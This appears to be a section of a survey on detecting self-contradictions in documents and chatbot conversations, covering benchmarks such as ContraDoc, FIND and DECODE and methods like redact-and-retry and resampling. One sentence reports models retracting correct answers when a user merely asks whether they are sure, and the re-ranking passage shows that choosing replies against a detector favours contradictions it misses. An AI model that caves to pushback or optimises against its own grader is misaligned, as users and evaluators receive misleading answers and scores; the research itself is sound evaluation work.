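In a direct test, researchers would stop a model just before it mentions Marlow's birth year a second time, then have it continue many times from that point. They could repeat this after moving the first mention closer, removing one of the source documents, or replacing the year with one the model learned well in training. Comparing how often the continuations contradict the first year would show how much each change matters.

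## Searching a finished text for conflicting statements

A checker can look for contradictions in a finished text by comparing statements two at a time or by reading the whole text and noting conflicts. Both methods involve six steps: splitting the text into claims, establishing what each claim refers to, choosing which claims to compare, judging them in context, quoting both passages, and reviewing the results. A model that reads the whole text at once does most of these steps without showing them.

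### The six steps

Suppose a 40-sentence history of the Calder Street library says near the start, "The council opened the library in 1931 and appointed Edith Marlow, who was 33, to run it." Near the end it says, "She was born in 1901 and retired at 60."

The first of these sentences makes three claims, about the opening, the appointment and Marlow's age. A program that only compares whole sentences can't find a conflict between two parts of one sentence. Splitting sentences into smaller claims solves that problem but leaves more claims to compare. For their study of workplace policies, As Sami and colleagues split the text at sentence boundaries and discarded pieces shorter than 15 characters, which were nearly always headings or stray numbers. The same rule would discard the line "Opened: 1934" in a fact box. A model that reads the whole text needs no splitting and could still check that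 line.

Next, the checker has to establish that "she" is Marlow and that 33 was her age in 1931. For pairwise comparison, the claim itself has to include this information, as in "Edith Marlow was 33 in 1931". In work by As Sami and colleagues, a model added a sentence before each clause describing what the clause does and whom it applies to, which raised the share of planted contradictions that their search step retrieved from 74 to 98 percent. A model with the whole text in its prompt already has this context, though it may fail to use it.

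The third step is to choose which claims to compare. A program can compare every pair in a short text, but in a long one it usually compares each claim only with those closest in meaning. It finds these with an embedding model, which turns each claim into a list of numbers so that similar claims get similar lists. By taking the 25 nearest neighbours of each clause, As Sami and colleagues reduced about 1.5 million pairs to about 31,000. Since a clause that contradicts another may not be among its nearest neighbours, they also had a model invent a contradiction of each clause, then ranked real clauses higher if they resembled the invented one. This might not help in the Marlow example, because the model could contradict "Marlow was 33 in 1931" with "Marlow was 30 in 1931", which doesn't look much like "Marlow was born in 1901" either. Reading the whole text avoids having to choose which claims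 to compare, and can also reveal conflicts that only appear when three or more statements are combined.

A pairwise judge, which decides whether two claims conflict, does better when it is also given the sentences around each claim. Sami and colleagues also tried giving the judge tools to search the documents, but this worked less well than showing it the five clauses on either side of each claim.

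The checker should then quote both conflicting passages. A program that compares passages in pairs already has them, while a model that has read the whole text must copy them out and may misquote them. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, therefore advise checking that the quoted words appear in the document.

Finally, a person reviews each flag, for instance by checking it against the five conditions for a strict contradiction. Lovering and colleagues argue that even an imprecise tool can be useful, because inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to verify. In their own study, however, financial experts who graded a model's flags as real, not real or unsure agreed on only 58.8 percent of them before discussing them, which suggests that verification isn't always easy.

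In the policy study, searching for pairs of clauses and then judging them gave F1 scores between 0.840 and 0.921. In matched comparisons, neither an NLI program nor a model given all the text in one prompt scored above 0.340. But the study used collections of dozens of documents, and every planted conflict was between two clauses, which suits a search for pairs. For a single article of 40 sentences, giving a model the whole text may work about as well.

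### The arithmetic of pairs

A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 sentences make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the pairs that don't conflict. In a perfectly consistent text it will raise

> 780 × 0.01 ≈ 8 false alarms.

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, the chance that it checks all 780 pairs without a false alarm is 0.99⁷⁸⁰, or about 1 in 2,500. If the text has one real contradiction and the judge catches it, about one flag in nine is correct. To limit false alarms to at most one consistent text in ten, the judge could wrongly flag only about 1 pair in 7,800.

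Splitting sentences into claims increases the number of false alarms. If each sentence contains three claims, the text has 120 claims and 7,140 pairs, and the same judge wrongly flags about 71 pairs.

Comparing each of the 40 sentences with its five nearest neighbours leaves at most 200 pairs, which would reduce the false alarms to two or fewer. The actual number would probably be higher, because a judge is most likely to err on pairs of similar sentences. The selection also misses some real contradictions. If it keeps 95 percent of them and the judge detects 90 percent of those, the search finds 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent.

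### ContraDoc

*CONTRADOC*, by Li and colleagues, is the best-known test of whole-text reading. Its eight types of contradiction appeared in the first section. It has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 with none. The documents are news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and they range from 100 to 2,200 tokens.

To make the contradictory documents, the researchers had GPT-4 pick statements from a document, contradict each one, and reword the contradiction so that it didn't merely change a word or two. A program then either inserted the new sentence elsewhere in the document or replaced the original with it. The program kept only versions that still read smoothly, according to automatic checks of how predictable the text was and whether neighbouring sentences followed from each other. Two annotators looked at each result with the relevant sentences highlighted,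 and the researchers reviewed disputed cases. In the final set, 271 contradictory documents have a replaced sentence and 178 have an inserted one. The consistent documents are mostly originals, plus some altered ones in which both annotators found no contradiction.

Li and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, the model answers yes or no to whether the document contradicts itself. In the second, the model is told that the document contains a contradiction and lists the five sentences most likely to reveal it. In the third, it answers yes or no and, if yes, quotes its evidence. The table shows the results as percentages of the 449 contradictory documents.

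| Model | Answered yes | Planted sentence among five listed | Answered yes and quoted the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 70.2 | 35.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 13.4 | 48.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama 2 | 38.3 | 20.4 | 13.8 |

These models are long obsolete, but the differences between columns are still instructive. GPT-4 could usually find the planted sentence when told there was one. When asked only whether a document contained a contradiction, however, it said yes for just 8 percent of the contradictory documents, and asking for evidence as well raised that to 39 percent. Llama 2 said yes too often. When asked for evidence, it did so for about 95 percent of the contradictory documents and 98 percent of the consistent ones.

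On the second task, GPT-4 found 88 percent of numeric contradictions and 85 percent of negations, but only 61 percent of contradictions about opinion and 50 percent of contradictions about emotion. Some of these misses may be reasonable judgments because, as the first section explained, the examples of opinion and emotion don't meet the strict test.

GPT-4 found 89 percent of contradictions between passages more than four sentences apart, 63 percent of those closer together and 51 percent of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues had expected distant contradictions to be harder to find. They suggest that the kind of contradiction varies with distance and affects detection more than distance itself does.

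### Human readers

Li and colleagues also gave 150 of the documents, half of them contradictory, to human readers. The readers both flagged the document and quoted the right sentence for 27 percent of the contradictory documents, and GPT-4 did both for 35 percent of the same documents.

Psychologists had seen such failures in human readers long before. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many didn't notice the contradictions. When those readers later recalled the text, they often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch propose that such readers rely too heavily on their overall interpretation of the text or on their prior beliefs. A reader who has accepted 1931 as the opening date may overlook 1934 or assume that it refers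 to a reopening.

People can miss contradictions even when told to look for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein gave readers this instruction and placed the conflicting sentences next to each other. Some readers still missed the conflict and then rated their understanding of the text as high.

More specific questions may help in finding contradictions. In one experiment in *Text validation*, people judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had read, and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In another, the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions, and people answered those based on inconsistent sentences about as well as those based on consistent ones. They had evidently taken in the facts but not compared them. GPT-4 also improved with a narrower question. When Li and colleagues gave it one of the two conflicting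 sentences and asked for the other, it succeeded 77 percent of the time.

### Measuring the evidence

A yes-or-no verdict can be right for the wrong reason. If a checker says that the Calder Street history contradicts itself but quotes two harmless sentences about the mill owner, it has given the right verdict and is of no use to an editor. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, use three measures of the quoted sentences:

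- **Evidence hit** is 1 if the model quotes every sentence it should have quoted, and 0 otherwise.
- **Evidence precision** is the share of the quoted sentences that belong to the correct evidence.
- **Evidence recall** is the share of the correct evidence that the model quotes.

Suppose the correct evidence is sentences 12 and 31, and the model quotes 12, 15 and 20. The hit score is 0 because sentence 31 is missing, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. No single measure is enough, because a model that quotes the entire document always scores a hit, and one that quotes only sentence 12 has perfect precision even though it misses sentence 31.

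When GPT-4o read the ContraDoc documents and answered in one go, it flagged 76.3 percent of the contradictory ones and quoted the planted sentence in 70.3 percent of those it flagged. Multiplying the two gives a hit rate of 53.6 percent over all the contradictory documents.

Precision is harder to interpret here because Tan and colleagues count only the planted sentence as correct evidence. Their prompt asks for "mutually contradictory sentences", so a model that follows it exactly quotes both the planted sentence and the one it conflicts with, and scores 50 percent. On the documents it correctly flagged, GPT-4o's precision was 34.9 percent, which is a better result when measured against 50 percent than against 100.

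### Redact and retry

A model often reports one contradiction and stops. Tan and colleagues propose a procedure for finding more:

1. Ask the model whether the text contradicts itself and, if so, to quote the conflicting sentences.
2. If it answers no, stop.
3. If it answers yes, delete the quoted sentences and ask again about what remains.
4. Repeat until the model answers no.
5. Keep the first verdict, and combine the sentences from every round.
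6. As an optional filter, show the model the combined list and have it keep only the sentences that really conflict, but at least one.

Each round leaves the model less text to search, and the remaining sentences stay in order. The researchers joined pairs of self-contradictory documents from ContraDoc to test the procedure on texts with more than one contradiction. The table gives GPT-4o's results.

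| Method | Hit rate, one planted contradiction | Sentences quoted | Hit rate, two planted contradictions | Evidence recall, two planted contradictions | Sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 53.6% | 2.1 | 0% | 35.1% | 2.0 |
| Redact and retry, no filter | 63.4% | 6.4 | 35.1% | 57.6% | 7.9 |
| Redact and retry, with filter | 57.1% | 2.3 | 5.4% | 37.8% | 2.5 |

Tan and colleagues recommend the filter because it keeps the list short. That is sensible for a text with one contradiction, but with two, the filter removes most of the benefit. It discarded about a third of the planted sentences that the earlier rounds had found, probably in part because the filter prompt contains only the quoted sentences, without the document. For someone correcting a text, finding more of its mistakes is worth the small effort of reading eight sentences.

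The procedure stops if the model judges a document consistent in the first round, so it can't catch contradictions missed there. It also doesn't withdraw false alarms. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 39.9 percent of the consistent documents, and without the filter it quoted an average of 6.4 sentences from each, as many as from the contradictory ones. Another method, in which the model reviews its answer and changes it unless it is very confident, cut false alarms to 14.4 percent of consistent documents, but the share of contradictory documents it caught fell to 49.0 percent.

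Deletion can also hide a conflict. If a history gives the opening date as 1931 in one sentence, 1934 in another and 1936 in a third, the model may quote only the first two. If an editor then deletes those two sentences, nothing left in the text conflicts with 1936. An editor who finds a conflict about a date should therefore search the original text for every other mention of that date.

### Newer judges

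Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested more recent models on ContraDoc's yes-or-no question. They compared GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. GPT-6 Sol missed 31 percent of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the consistent ones, for an average success rate of 77.7 percent across the two groups. The best decision model, from Perplexity, averaged 75.0 percent at under 1 percent of the cost. It missed more of the contradictory documents (45 percent) but wrongly flagged fewer of the consistent ones (5 percent).

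GPT-6 Sol did much better than GPT-4, which missed 92 percent. The result may still understate GPT-6 Sol's ability, because the researchers asked for a verdict without an explanation, and asking for evidence had helped GPT-4. However, scoring only the verdict also counts right answers based on the wrong evidence.

The way the researchers planted a contradiction affected detection more than the choice of judge. GPT-6 Sol caught 93 percent of contradictions made by inserting a sentence but only 53 percent of those made by replacing one, and Perplexity's model caught 91 and 32 percent. An insertion leaves both the original statement and its contradiction in the text. A replacement removes the original, so the new sentence conflicts only with other statements that depended on it. Distant contradictions may have been easier to catch partly because more of them were insertions, since a program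 can insert a sentence far from the original, while a replacement is likely to conflict with nearby sentences.

In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) had a model write 50 legal documents for an imaginary aerospace company and planted contradictions within and between them. Human evaluators noticed the contradictions in only 43 percent of cases. To search the documents, a program paired each sentence with up to five similar ones. An NLI model labelled each pair, and GPT-4o then judged the pairs labelled contradictory or labelled with low confidence. Where the two models disagreed, the program used the label from the more confident one.

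For contradictions within a document, the NLI model alone had a precision of about 37 percent and a recall of 81.6 percent. GPT-4o alone had a precision of 74.4 percent and a recall of 76.3 percent, and the two combined reached 89.5 percent on both measures, which implies that they found 34 of 38 real contradictions and raised four false alarms. The researchers tested 100 pairs, made up of the planted contradictions and pairs that at least one method had flagged. This sample excludes any contradiction that was neither planted nor flagged, so the true recall could be lower.

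A careful reader would have avoided some of the errors. The combined method missed a conflict between one sentence requiring all joint projects begun after 10 April 2024 to follow a framework and another exempting the same projects from it. It also flagged a contradiction between a rule that summaries go to the opposing party automatically "upon submission" and a rule that two people must approve them before submission. Both rules can hold because the approval comes first.

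### Too many flags

Half of the ContraDoc documents contradict themselves, a far higher share than in ordinary model output. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 answers, 20 of them self-contradictory, with a judge that performs as GPT-6 Sol did on ContraDoc. The judge would find about 14 of the 20 but also flag about 127 of the 980 consistent answers, so only one flag in ten would be correct. Perplexity's model would find 11 and raise 49 false alarms, so nearly one flag in five would be correct, even though its average success rate on ContraDoc was lower. When contradictions are rare, precision depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate.

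Some models flag nearly every document. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) altered thousands of real contracts and asked models whether each contract, altered or not, contained any discrepancies. In one test, where the planted conflicts were between sections, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 90.1 percent, a precision of 48.2 percent and an accuracy of 47.1 percent. These figures imply that about half of the contracts were altered and that the model flagged about 95 percent of the unaltered ones, so its answers didn't help to tell the two apart. Some of those flags could be correct, since real contracts may contain discrepancies of their own, but the prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", so a reader couldn't check what the model had found.

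### Conflicts that no sentence states

Many contradictions, like the one about Marlow's age, become apparent only through calculation or inference. Lovering and colleagues built a benchmark called FIND from 500 long documents, mostly financial and economic reports, in which experts had planted inconsistencies. In one document, a table of school enrolment gives a total of 5,155, but its five rows add up to 5,208. Searching for similar sentences would probably not help here, because the stated total conflicts with the sum of the rows, not with another sentence.

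The researchers ran models on late drafts of their own paper and found five inconsistencies. The published version may contain another. It reports that GPT-5 flagged 196 possible inconsistencies in 50 research papers and that 136 of them (69.4 percent) were real. A table splits the same papers into two groups of 25 and gives the share of real flags as 72.1 percent in one and 70.1 percent in the other. The overall share can't be lower than the share in both groups, unless the table averages in some other way, such as giving each paper equal weight. To notice the conflict, a checker would need all three percentages and would need to know that the two groups make up the whole set.

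### Planted and natural contradictions

Nearly all of these scores come from planted contradictions. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87 percent of the conflicts were synthetic. Planting contradictions lets researchers know in advance what a search should find, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their planted contradictions don't always resemble human mistakes.

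GPT-5 found 64 percent of the planted inconsistencies in the FIND benchmark. Kensho, the company behind the benchmark, later reported 76 percent for GPT-5.5 in a post titled *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). About 29 percent of FIND's test cases are structural faults, such as a reference to the wrong table, and many of those aren't contradictions.

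For natural errors, the researchers used 25 research papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version. GPT-5 found the known error in 12 of them. The best models found only 7 to 11 percent of the errors that analysts had identified in 45 financial reports. Most of those errors were wrong sums in long tables, and the evidence for each was spread across 19 passages on average, compared with five for planted errors. The financial reports are therefore weak evidence that natural errors are inherently harder to find than planted ones.

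Length is another obstacle. For the two best models in the original study, recall fell by about 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens, after adjusting for the source and the type of error. Li and colleagues had found no clear effect of length, but their longest documents had only 2,200 tokens. At that rate, 2,200 tokens would lower recall by only about 0.6 points, too little for their test to detect.

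A flag that looks like a false alarm can also be correct. When experts reviewed flags from GPT-5 that didn't match the inconsistencies planted in FIND, they judged about half to be real errors that the documents' authors had missed. A benchmark that counts every unmatched flag as a mistake will therefore understate a checker's precision.

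## Checking a conversation for contradictions across turns

Suppose a model says in its first reply that the Calder Street library opened in 1931 and in its fifth that it opened in 1934. Each reply may be consistent on its own, but the model has contradicted itself. To find such contradictions, a checker can treat all of the model's replies in a conversation as a single text. The checker needs the user's messages to understand that text, but they aren't part of it.

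*CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. In one, a user asks a chatbot which animals it likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". When the user asks which animals it dislikes, it names cats. Without the question, the first answer expresses no preference. In the other example, a user asks whether the chatbot likes noodles, and it says that it loves rice. When the user asks about noodles again, it says "I dislike!" The two replies look contradictory side by side, but the first is about rice and the second is about noodles.

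Chatbots also make claims about themselves. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) quotes one that describes itself as a stay-at-home mom and then says it doesn't have any kids yet. Checking facts can't resolve this contradiction, because a program is not a mother. If the user had asked the model to play a character, the earlier point about fiction would apply.

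### Changes of mind and corrections

A model that openly withdraws an earlier claim in a later reply has not contradicted itself, just as a correction in the middle of a text is not a contradiction. *AbductionBench* (2026) applies the same rule to a model's reasoning steps. Its judge counts a contradiction as unresolved only if the model never acknowledges or corrects it.

The user can also change what is true in the conversation. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), which presents a program that scores conversations, gives the example of a user launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day". The assistant says the slogan will attract young professionals who want an energetic start. The user then changes the slogan to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind", and the assistant describes people who want a calm morning. To avoid wrongly flagging this as a contradiction, the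 program looks for signs of a revision, such as "change that to", and leaves the old slogan out of its comparison.

That works because the user decides what the slogan is, whereas nobody in the conversation can decide when a library opened. If the user writes "Wasn't it 1934?" and the model starts giving 1934 as the date, it has contradicted its earlier answer of 1931 unless it also retracts that answer. Models sometimes retract a correct answer merely because a user asks whether they are sure, which leaves a mistake in the conversation but no contradiction.

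Sometimes the user's own messages conflict. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) deals with follow-up requests that clash with an earlier requirement the user never withdrew. For example, a user might ask for a week of vegetarian dinners and later ask for a chicken recipe for Thursday. The model should probably ask whether the requirement still stands, although it wouldn't contradict itself by supplying the recipe.

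### Three kinds of contradiction in chat

Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each. Most of the contradictions fell into three categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a sentence | 16% | A user asks whether the chatbot has children. It answers, "No, I only have a daughter." |
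| Role confusion | 18% | The chatbot says that it is in its third year of junior high and asks about the user, who replies only "Emm". The chatbot then says that it is older and in its third year of senior high. |
| Against the history | 54% | The chatbot says that it is in Beijing. A user asks where it is, and it says Shanghai. |

Role confusion can only happen in a conversation. In the example, the chatbot answers its own question as if it were the user. The remaining cases mostly conflicted with facts about the world or with the time of the chat.

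Contradictions were rare in ordinary chats, so Zheng and colleagues used software to write follow-up messages designed to provoke them, and people labelled the chatbots' replies. This produced 11,660 short conversations, 37 percent of them contradictory. Very short messages such as "Emm" led the chatbot PLATO to confuse roles 27 percent of the time. Asking "Do you know...?" about something the user had just said led another, EVA, to contradict the conversation history 62 percent of the time.

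Some of these cases fail the strict test. In one, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot replies that the flowers are beautiful and that autumn is its lucky season. When the user then asks which season they bloom in, the chatbot says it doesn't know. It failed to use what the user told it, but it had never claimed to know the answer. Both chatbots are long obsolete, so the categories are now more useful than the percentages.

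Zheng and colleagues then trained detectors on these conversations. One given only the chatbot's two replies was right 75.7 percent of the time, and one given the whole conversation was right 78.6 percent. The extra context, however, made that detector worse at recognising role confusion, perhaps because the user's first message was a distraction. The best result, 80.4 percent, came from running three detectors in turn, one for each category, and giving each only the messages it needed.

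### DECODE and its two detectors

Nie and colleagues introduced the DECODE dataset in 2020. To make it, online workers read part of a conversation between two people and added one or two messages, so that the last message contradicted something earlier. They also marked the earlier messages it contradicted. Each worker had to pass a short test first and could write at most 20 examples.

The workers deliberately wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three other people checked about 6,300 of these, and all three saw a contradiction in 65 percent. Nie and colleagues used only the 4,121 unanimous cases for validation and testing. (One table in the paper gives 6,214, which conflicts with the text and the table's own percentages.) They added an equal number of dialogues without planted contradictions, drawn from the same sources.

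They then compared two detectors, both based on RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained to label text. The first reads the entire history, with markers showing who is speaking, and estimates the probability that the last message contradicts it. The second pairs the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker, estimates a probability for every pair and keeps the highest:

> score = max f(earlier message, last message)

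Here f is the detector's estimate for one pair. If a speaker has written three earlier messages and the estimates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the score is 0.85. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags the last message, and it can also identify which earlier message conflicts with the last one. However, the detector doesn't receive the other speaker's messages, so it would probably miss the chatbot's contradiction about liking cats.

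The table gives the accuracy of both detectors after training on DECODE.

| Test | Whole history | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues completed by workers | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| Conversations with real chatbots | 70.03% | 84.69% |
| Workers' dialogues with the contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

For the second test, people talked to a range of chatbots, sometimes with instructions to make the chatbots contradict themselves. Nie and colleagues selected 764 of these conversations, half of which ended in a contradiction, and three more people verified each label.

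The third test suggests why the whole-history detector did well on the first test and badly on the second. In one dialogue, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting and later says it sounds delicious. The test removes the first remark, so the second no longer contradicts anything. The whole-history detector still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of the dialogues edited this way, so it must have been relying on something other than the conflict between the remarks.

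Nie and colleagues conclude that the whole-conversation detector had learned superficial patterns in the training data. One likely pattern is the style of the last message, which workers wrote on instruction in the contradictory dialogues but which came from ordinary conversation in the others. A detector could score well on these dialogues by recognising abrupt or forced endings, but real chatbots don't contradict themselves in the same style as the workers. The pair-based detector had less opportunity to learn this shortcut because it was trained on separate pairs of messages, and the same ending could appear in both contradictory and non-contradictory pairs.

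### From a balanced test to whole conversations

An accuracy of 84.69 percent sounds good enough for practical use, but half of the dialogues in that test ended in a contradiction. Nie and colleagues also ran the pair-based detector on the complete chats behind the test. These contained 8,933 messages, of which 381, or 4.3 percent, were contradictions. The detector had a recall of 74.28 percent and a precision of 23.94 percent, which gives

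> correct flags: 381 × 0.7428 ≈ 283
>
> all flags: 283 ÷ 0.2394 ≈ 1,180

About 900 of the 1,180 flags were false alarms. A reviewer would have to read four flagged messages to find one contradiction, and the detector would still have missed 98 others. A program that never flagged anything would have classified 95.73 percent of the messages correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when contradictions are rare.

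The smaller share of contradictions in the full chats explains much, but not all, of the drop in precision. If the detector had the same recall in the balanced test as in the full chats, its accuracy there implies that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 382 consistent endings, or 4.7 percent. Its precision would have been 283 ÷ (283 + 18), or 94 percent. At the same false-alarm rate, the 8,552 consistent messages in the full chats would have produced about 400 false alarms, for a precision of 41 percent. The detector actually produced more than twice that many false alarms. The balanced test may have been easier because people had verified that its consistent endings were clearly consistent.

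Precision would be even lower for a chatbot that contradicted itself less often. The 4.3 percent rate may be unusually high, since some people were trying to provoke the chatbots.

The detector was more useful for comparing chatbots than for judging single messages. Its average score for each chatbot correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. An average can rank chatbots correctly despite many false alarms if they are about equally common for all the chatbots.

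### Why a detector can't grade its own choices

Nie and colleagues also used the detector to prevent contradictions. They had BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, produce several candidate replies, which they ranked by the detector's contradiction scores. The conversations came from the same chats, with equal numbers of contradictory and consistent messages, so the percentages below don't show how often BlenderBot contradicted itself in ordinary use.

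| How BlenderBot produced its replies | Flagged by the detector | Contradictory according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Beam search produces several high-probability replies that tend to be slight variations of each other, so if the detector flagged the first, it often flagged the rest too. Top-k sampling gives more varied replies because it draws each token at random from the k most probable ones. Here k was 40, and re-ranking could nearly always find a reply that the detector did not flag.

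Re-ranking lowered the share of sampled replies that the detector flagged as contradictory by 27.9 percentage points, to almost zero. The share that people judged contradictory fell by only 6.2 points, though the two shares had been close before re-ranking.

The gap arises because re-ranking favours contradictory replies that the detector misses, as well as consistent ones. Suppose a chatbot has said that it lives in Beijing, and all ten of its candidate replies now place it in another city. The detector flags nine of them but misses the tenth because of its unusual wording. Re-ranking then selects the tenth, so the user receives a contradiction that the detector does not count.

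If the system had drawn replies at random from one large pool and discarded those the detector flagged, about 12 percent of the remaining replies would have been contradictory, according to a rough calculation using the detector's error rates on the full chats. People found contradictions in 25.6 percent of the replies the system actually chose. The system was choosing among candidate replies to one particular message, and when most of them were contradictory, searching for one that passed was likely to turn up a contradiction the detector missed. A fair grade therefore has to come from people or from a detector that wasn't used to choose the replies, preferably one trained differently.

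### Rewriting contradictory dialogues

A system can rewrite a contradictory reply instead of choosing among replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models to detect a contradiction, explain it and revise the dialogue. In one of their examples, a speaker says they can't eat spicy food but later claims to eat it every day. The model can change one statement, usually the later one, or change both and adjust the dialogue between them.

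A detector flagged 49.34 percent of the test dialogues as contradictory before revision. After a trained version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters revised them, the detector flagged 5.13 percent, or 3.85 percent if the model also received an explanation of the contradiction. Explanations helped every model that Wen and colleagues tested both with and without them.

These figures come from a detector rather than human judges, and the detector may have learned a shortcut much like the one in DECODE. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues in the training data, while the consistent ones came from two existing collections, so a detector could tell them apart partly by recognising ChatGPT's style. That could help explain how training raised one model's accuracy from 63.8 to 97.4 percent. Revision by another model may also remove signs of that style, so fewer flags don't necessarily mean the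 contradictions are gone.

In a live conversation, rewriting works only on a reply that the user hasn't seen. If the earlier statement was the mistaken one, the model has to correct it openly.

### Newer models and the whole conversation

Detecting contradictions by reading the whole conversation now works much better than it did in 2020. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier message and 250 without a contradiction. Given each full conversation, GPT-5 detected contradictions with 91.6 percent precision and 86.8 percent recall.

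Lewis and colleagues also tried splitting each reply into separate claims and checking them against a stored list of earlier claims. GPT-5's recall fell to 15.2 percent when the judge didn't see the conversation, and rose to 86.4 percent when it did. In one example, one claim was that the assistant's brother lives out of town and another was that he lives in the city. Taken alone, these could describe two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

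The list of claims still helped weaker models. Removing it while keeping the conversation lowered DeepSeek-V3's F1 score from 72.7 to 50.0, but GPT-5's only from 86.1 to 85.1. A strong model can apparently find the relevant earlier statement without the list. Llama 3.1 8B, given the whole conversation and no list, caught 94.4 percent of the contradictions, but only because it flagged nearly every dialogue as contradictory.

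Even GPT-5's result depends on the test being balanced. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 consistent dialogues, or 8 percent. At the same error rates, it would find about 331 of the 381 contradictions in the full DECODE chats but raise about 680 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong.

### Small shifts between turns

Contradictions between turns can be much less obvious than a conflict between two cities or two dates. In the first section's example from the instructions for *RankJudge*, "primary factor" changes to "one of several factors". The instructions require different wording each time so that a judge can't find the conflict by matching phrases. In the consistent version, the assistant has to keep the scope and strength of its earlier claims or explain what has changed.

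Each test item contains two conversations about the same document, one with a single flaw. A judge model gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. The 21 judges were either all right or all wrong on only 2 of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed the automatic checks, compared with 52 of 156 pairs in which the assistant invented an answer. Weaker judges often labelled a self-contradiction as evasion (avoiding the question). They may have detected a problem without identifying the two conflicting statements.

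The judges' ranking depended partly on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. As with re-ranking, a model that helped produce the text is a poor choice of judge.

In the main test, judges are also told that one of the conversations has a flaw, so the test can't measure how often they would wrongly flag a consistent one. In a smaller test, judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the consistent conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was under 1 point.

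A small shift between replies may not be a contradiction, but several can add up to one. Suppose a model says a mill owner's gift was the main reason the council built the Calder Street library. A few replies later the model calls it one of several reasons, and by the end it calls it a minor one. The first two statements can both be true, and so can the last two, but the first and last can't. A checker that compares each reply only with the one before it would miss the contradiction.

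## Using a second sample to expose and revise errors

The checks in the last two sections compare statements a model has already written. Another approach is to take one statement and prompt the model for a second to compare with it. If a model generates 1898 as Edith Marlow's birth year and 1901 when prompted again, at least one answer is wrong, and an editor can know this without looking anything up.

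In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) use a second sample to find doubtful details and delete them. The often-quoted figure that 17.7 percent of ChatGPT's sentences contradict themselves comes from this study. It counts conflicts between a statement in the text and a resampled one, so a reader of the text sees only one of the two.

### The method

The method needs a model that writes and a judge model, which can be the same model. The writing model first answers a request such as "Please tell me about William T. Freeman", who is a computer scientist at MIT. The method then works through the answer one sentence at a time:

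1. A small program extracts each fact as a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States", the subject is "He", the relation is "was born" and the rest supplies the object.
2. The method hides the object and has the writing model write the sentence again. The prompt contains all the text before the sentence and the triple with a blank, (He; was born; _), and asks for as little other information as possible.
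3. The judge model reads both versions along with the earlier text, explains whether they contradict each other, and then answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the judge model deletes the conflicting detail from the original sentence and keeps the rest. It may not add anything from the second version.
5. After three passes through the whole text, the method drops any sentence that still conflicts with a new version.

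In the Freeman example, ChatGPT's second version was "He was born in 1960." Acting as the judge, ChatGPT recognised the conflict between 1955 and 1960 and shortened the original sentence to "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." According to Wikipedia, Freeman was born in 1957, so the revision removed a false date but did not supply the correct one.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before answering, rather than to answer yes or no immediately, raised recall from 65.4 to 83.2 percent. Precision stayed at about 84 percent.

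### Results from 2023

Mündler and colleagues had four models each describe 30 subjects three times, for a total of 360 descriptions. The subjects ranged from Homer Simpson to a season of Austrian ice hockey. Two people labelled each pair of sentences and then discussed their disagreements. All the results in the table use ChatGPT as the judge.

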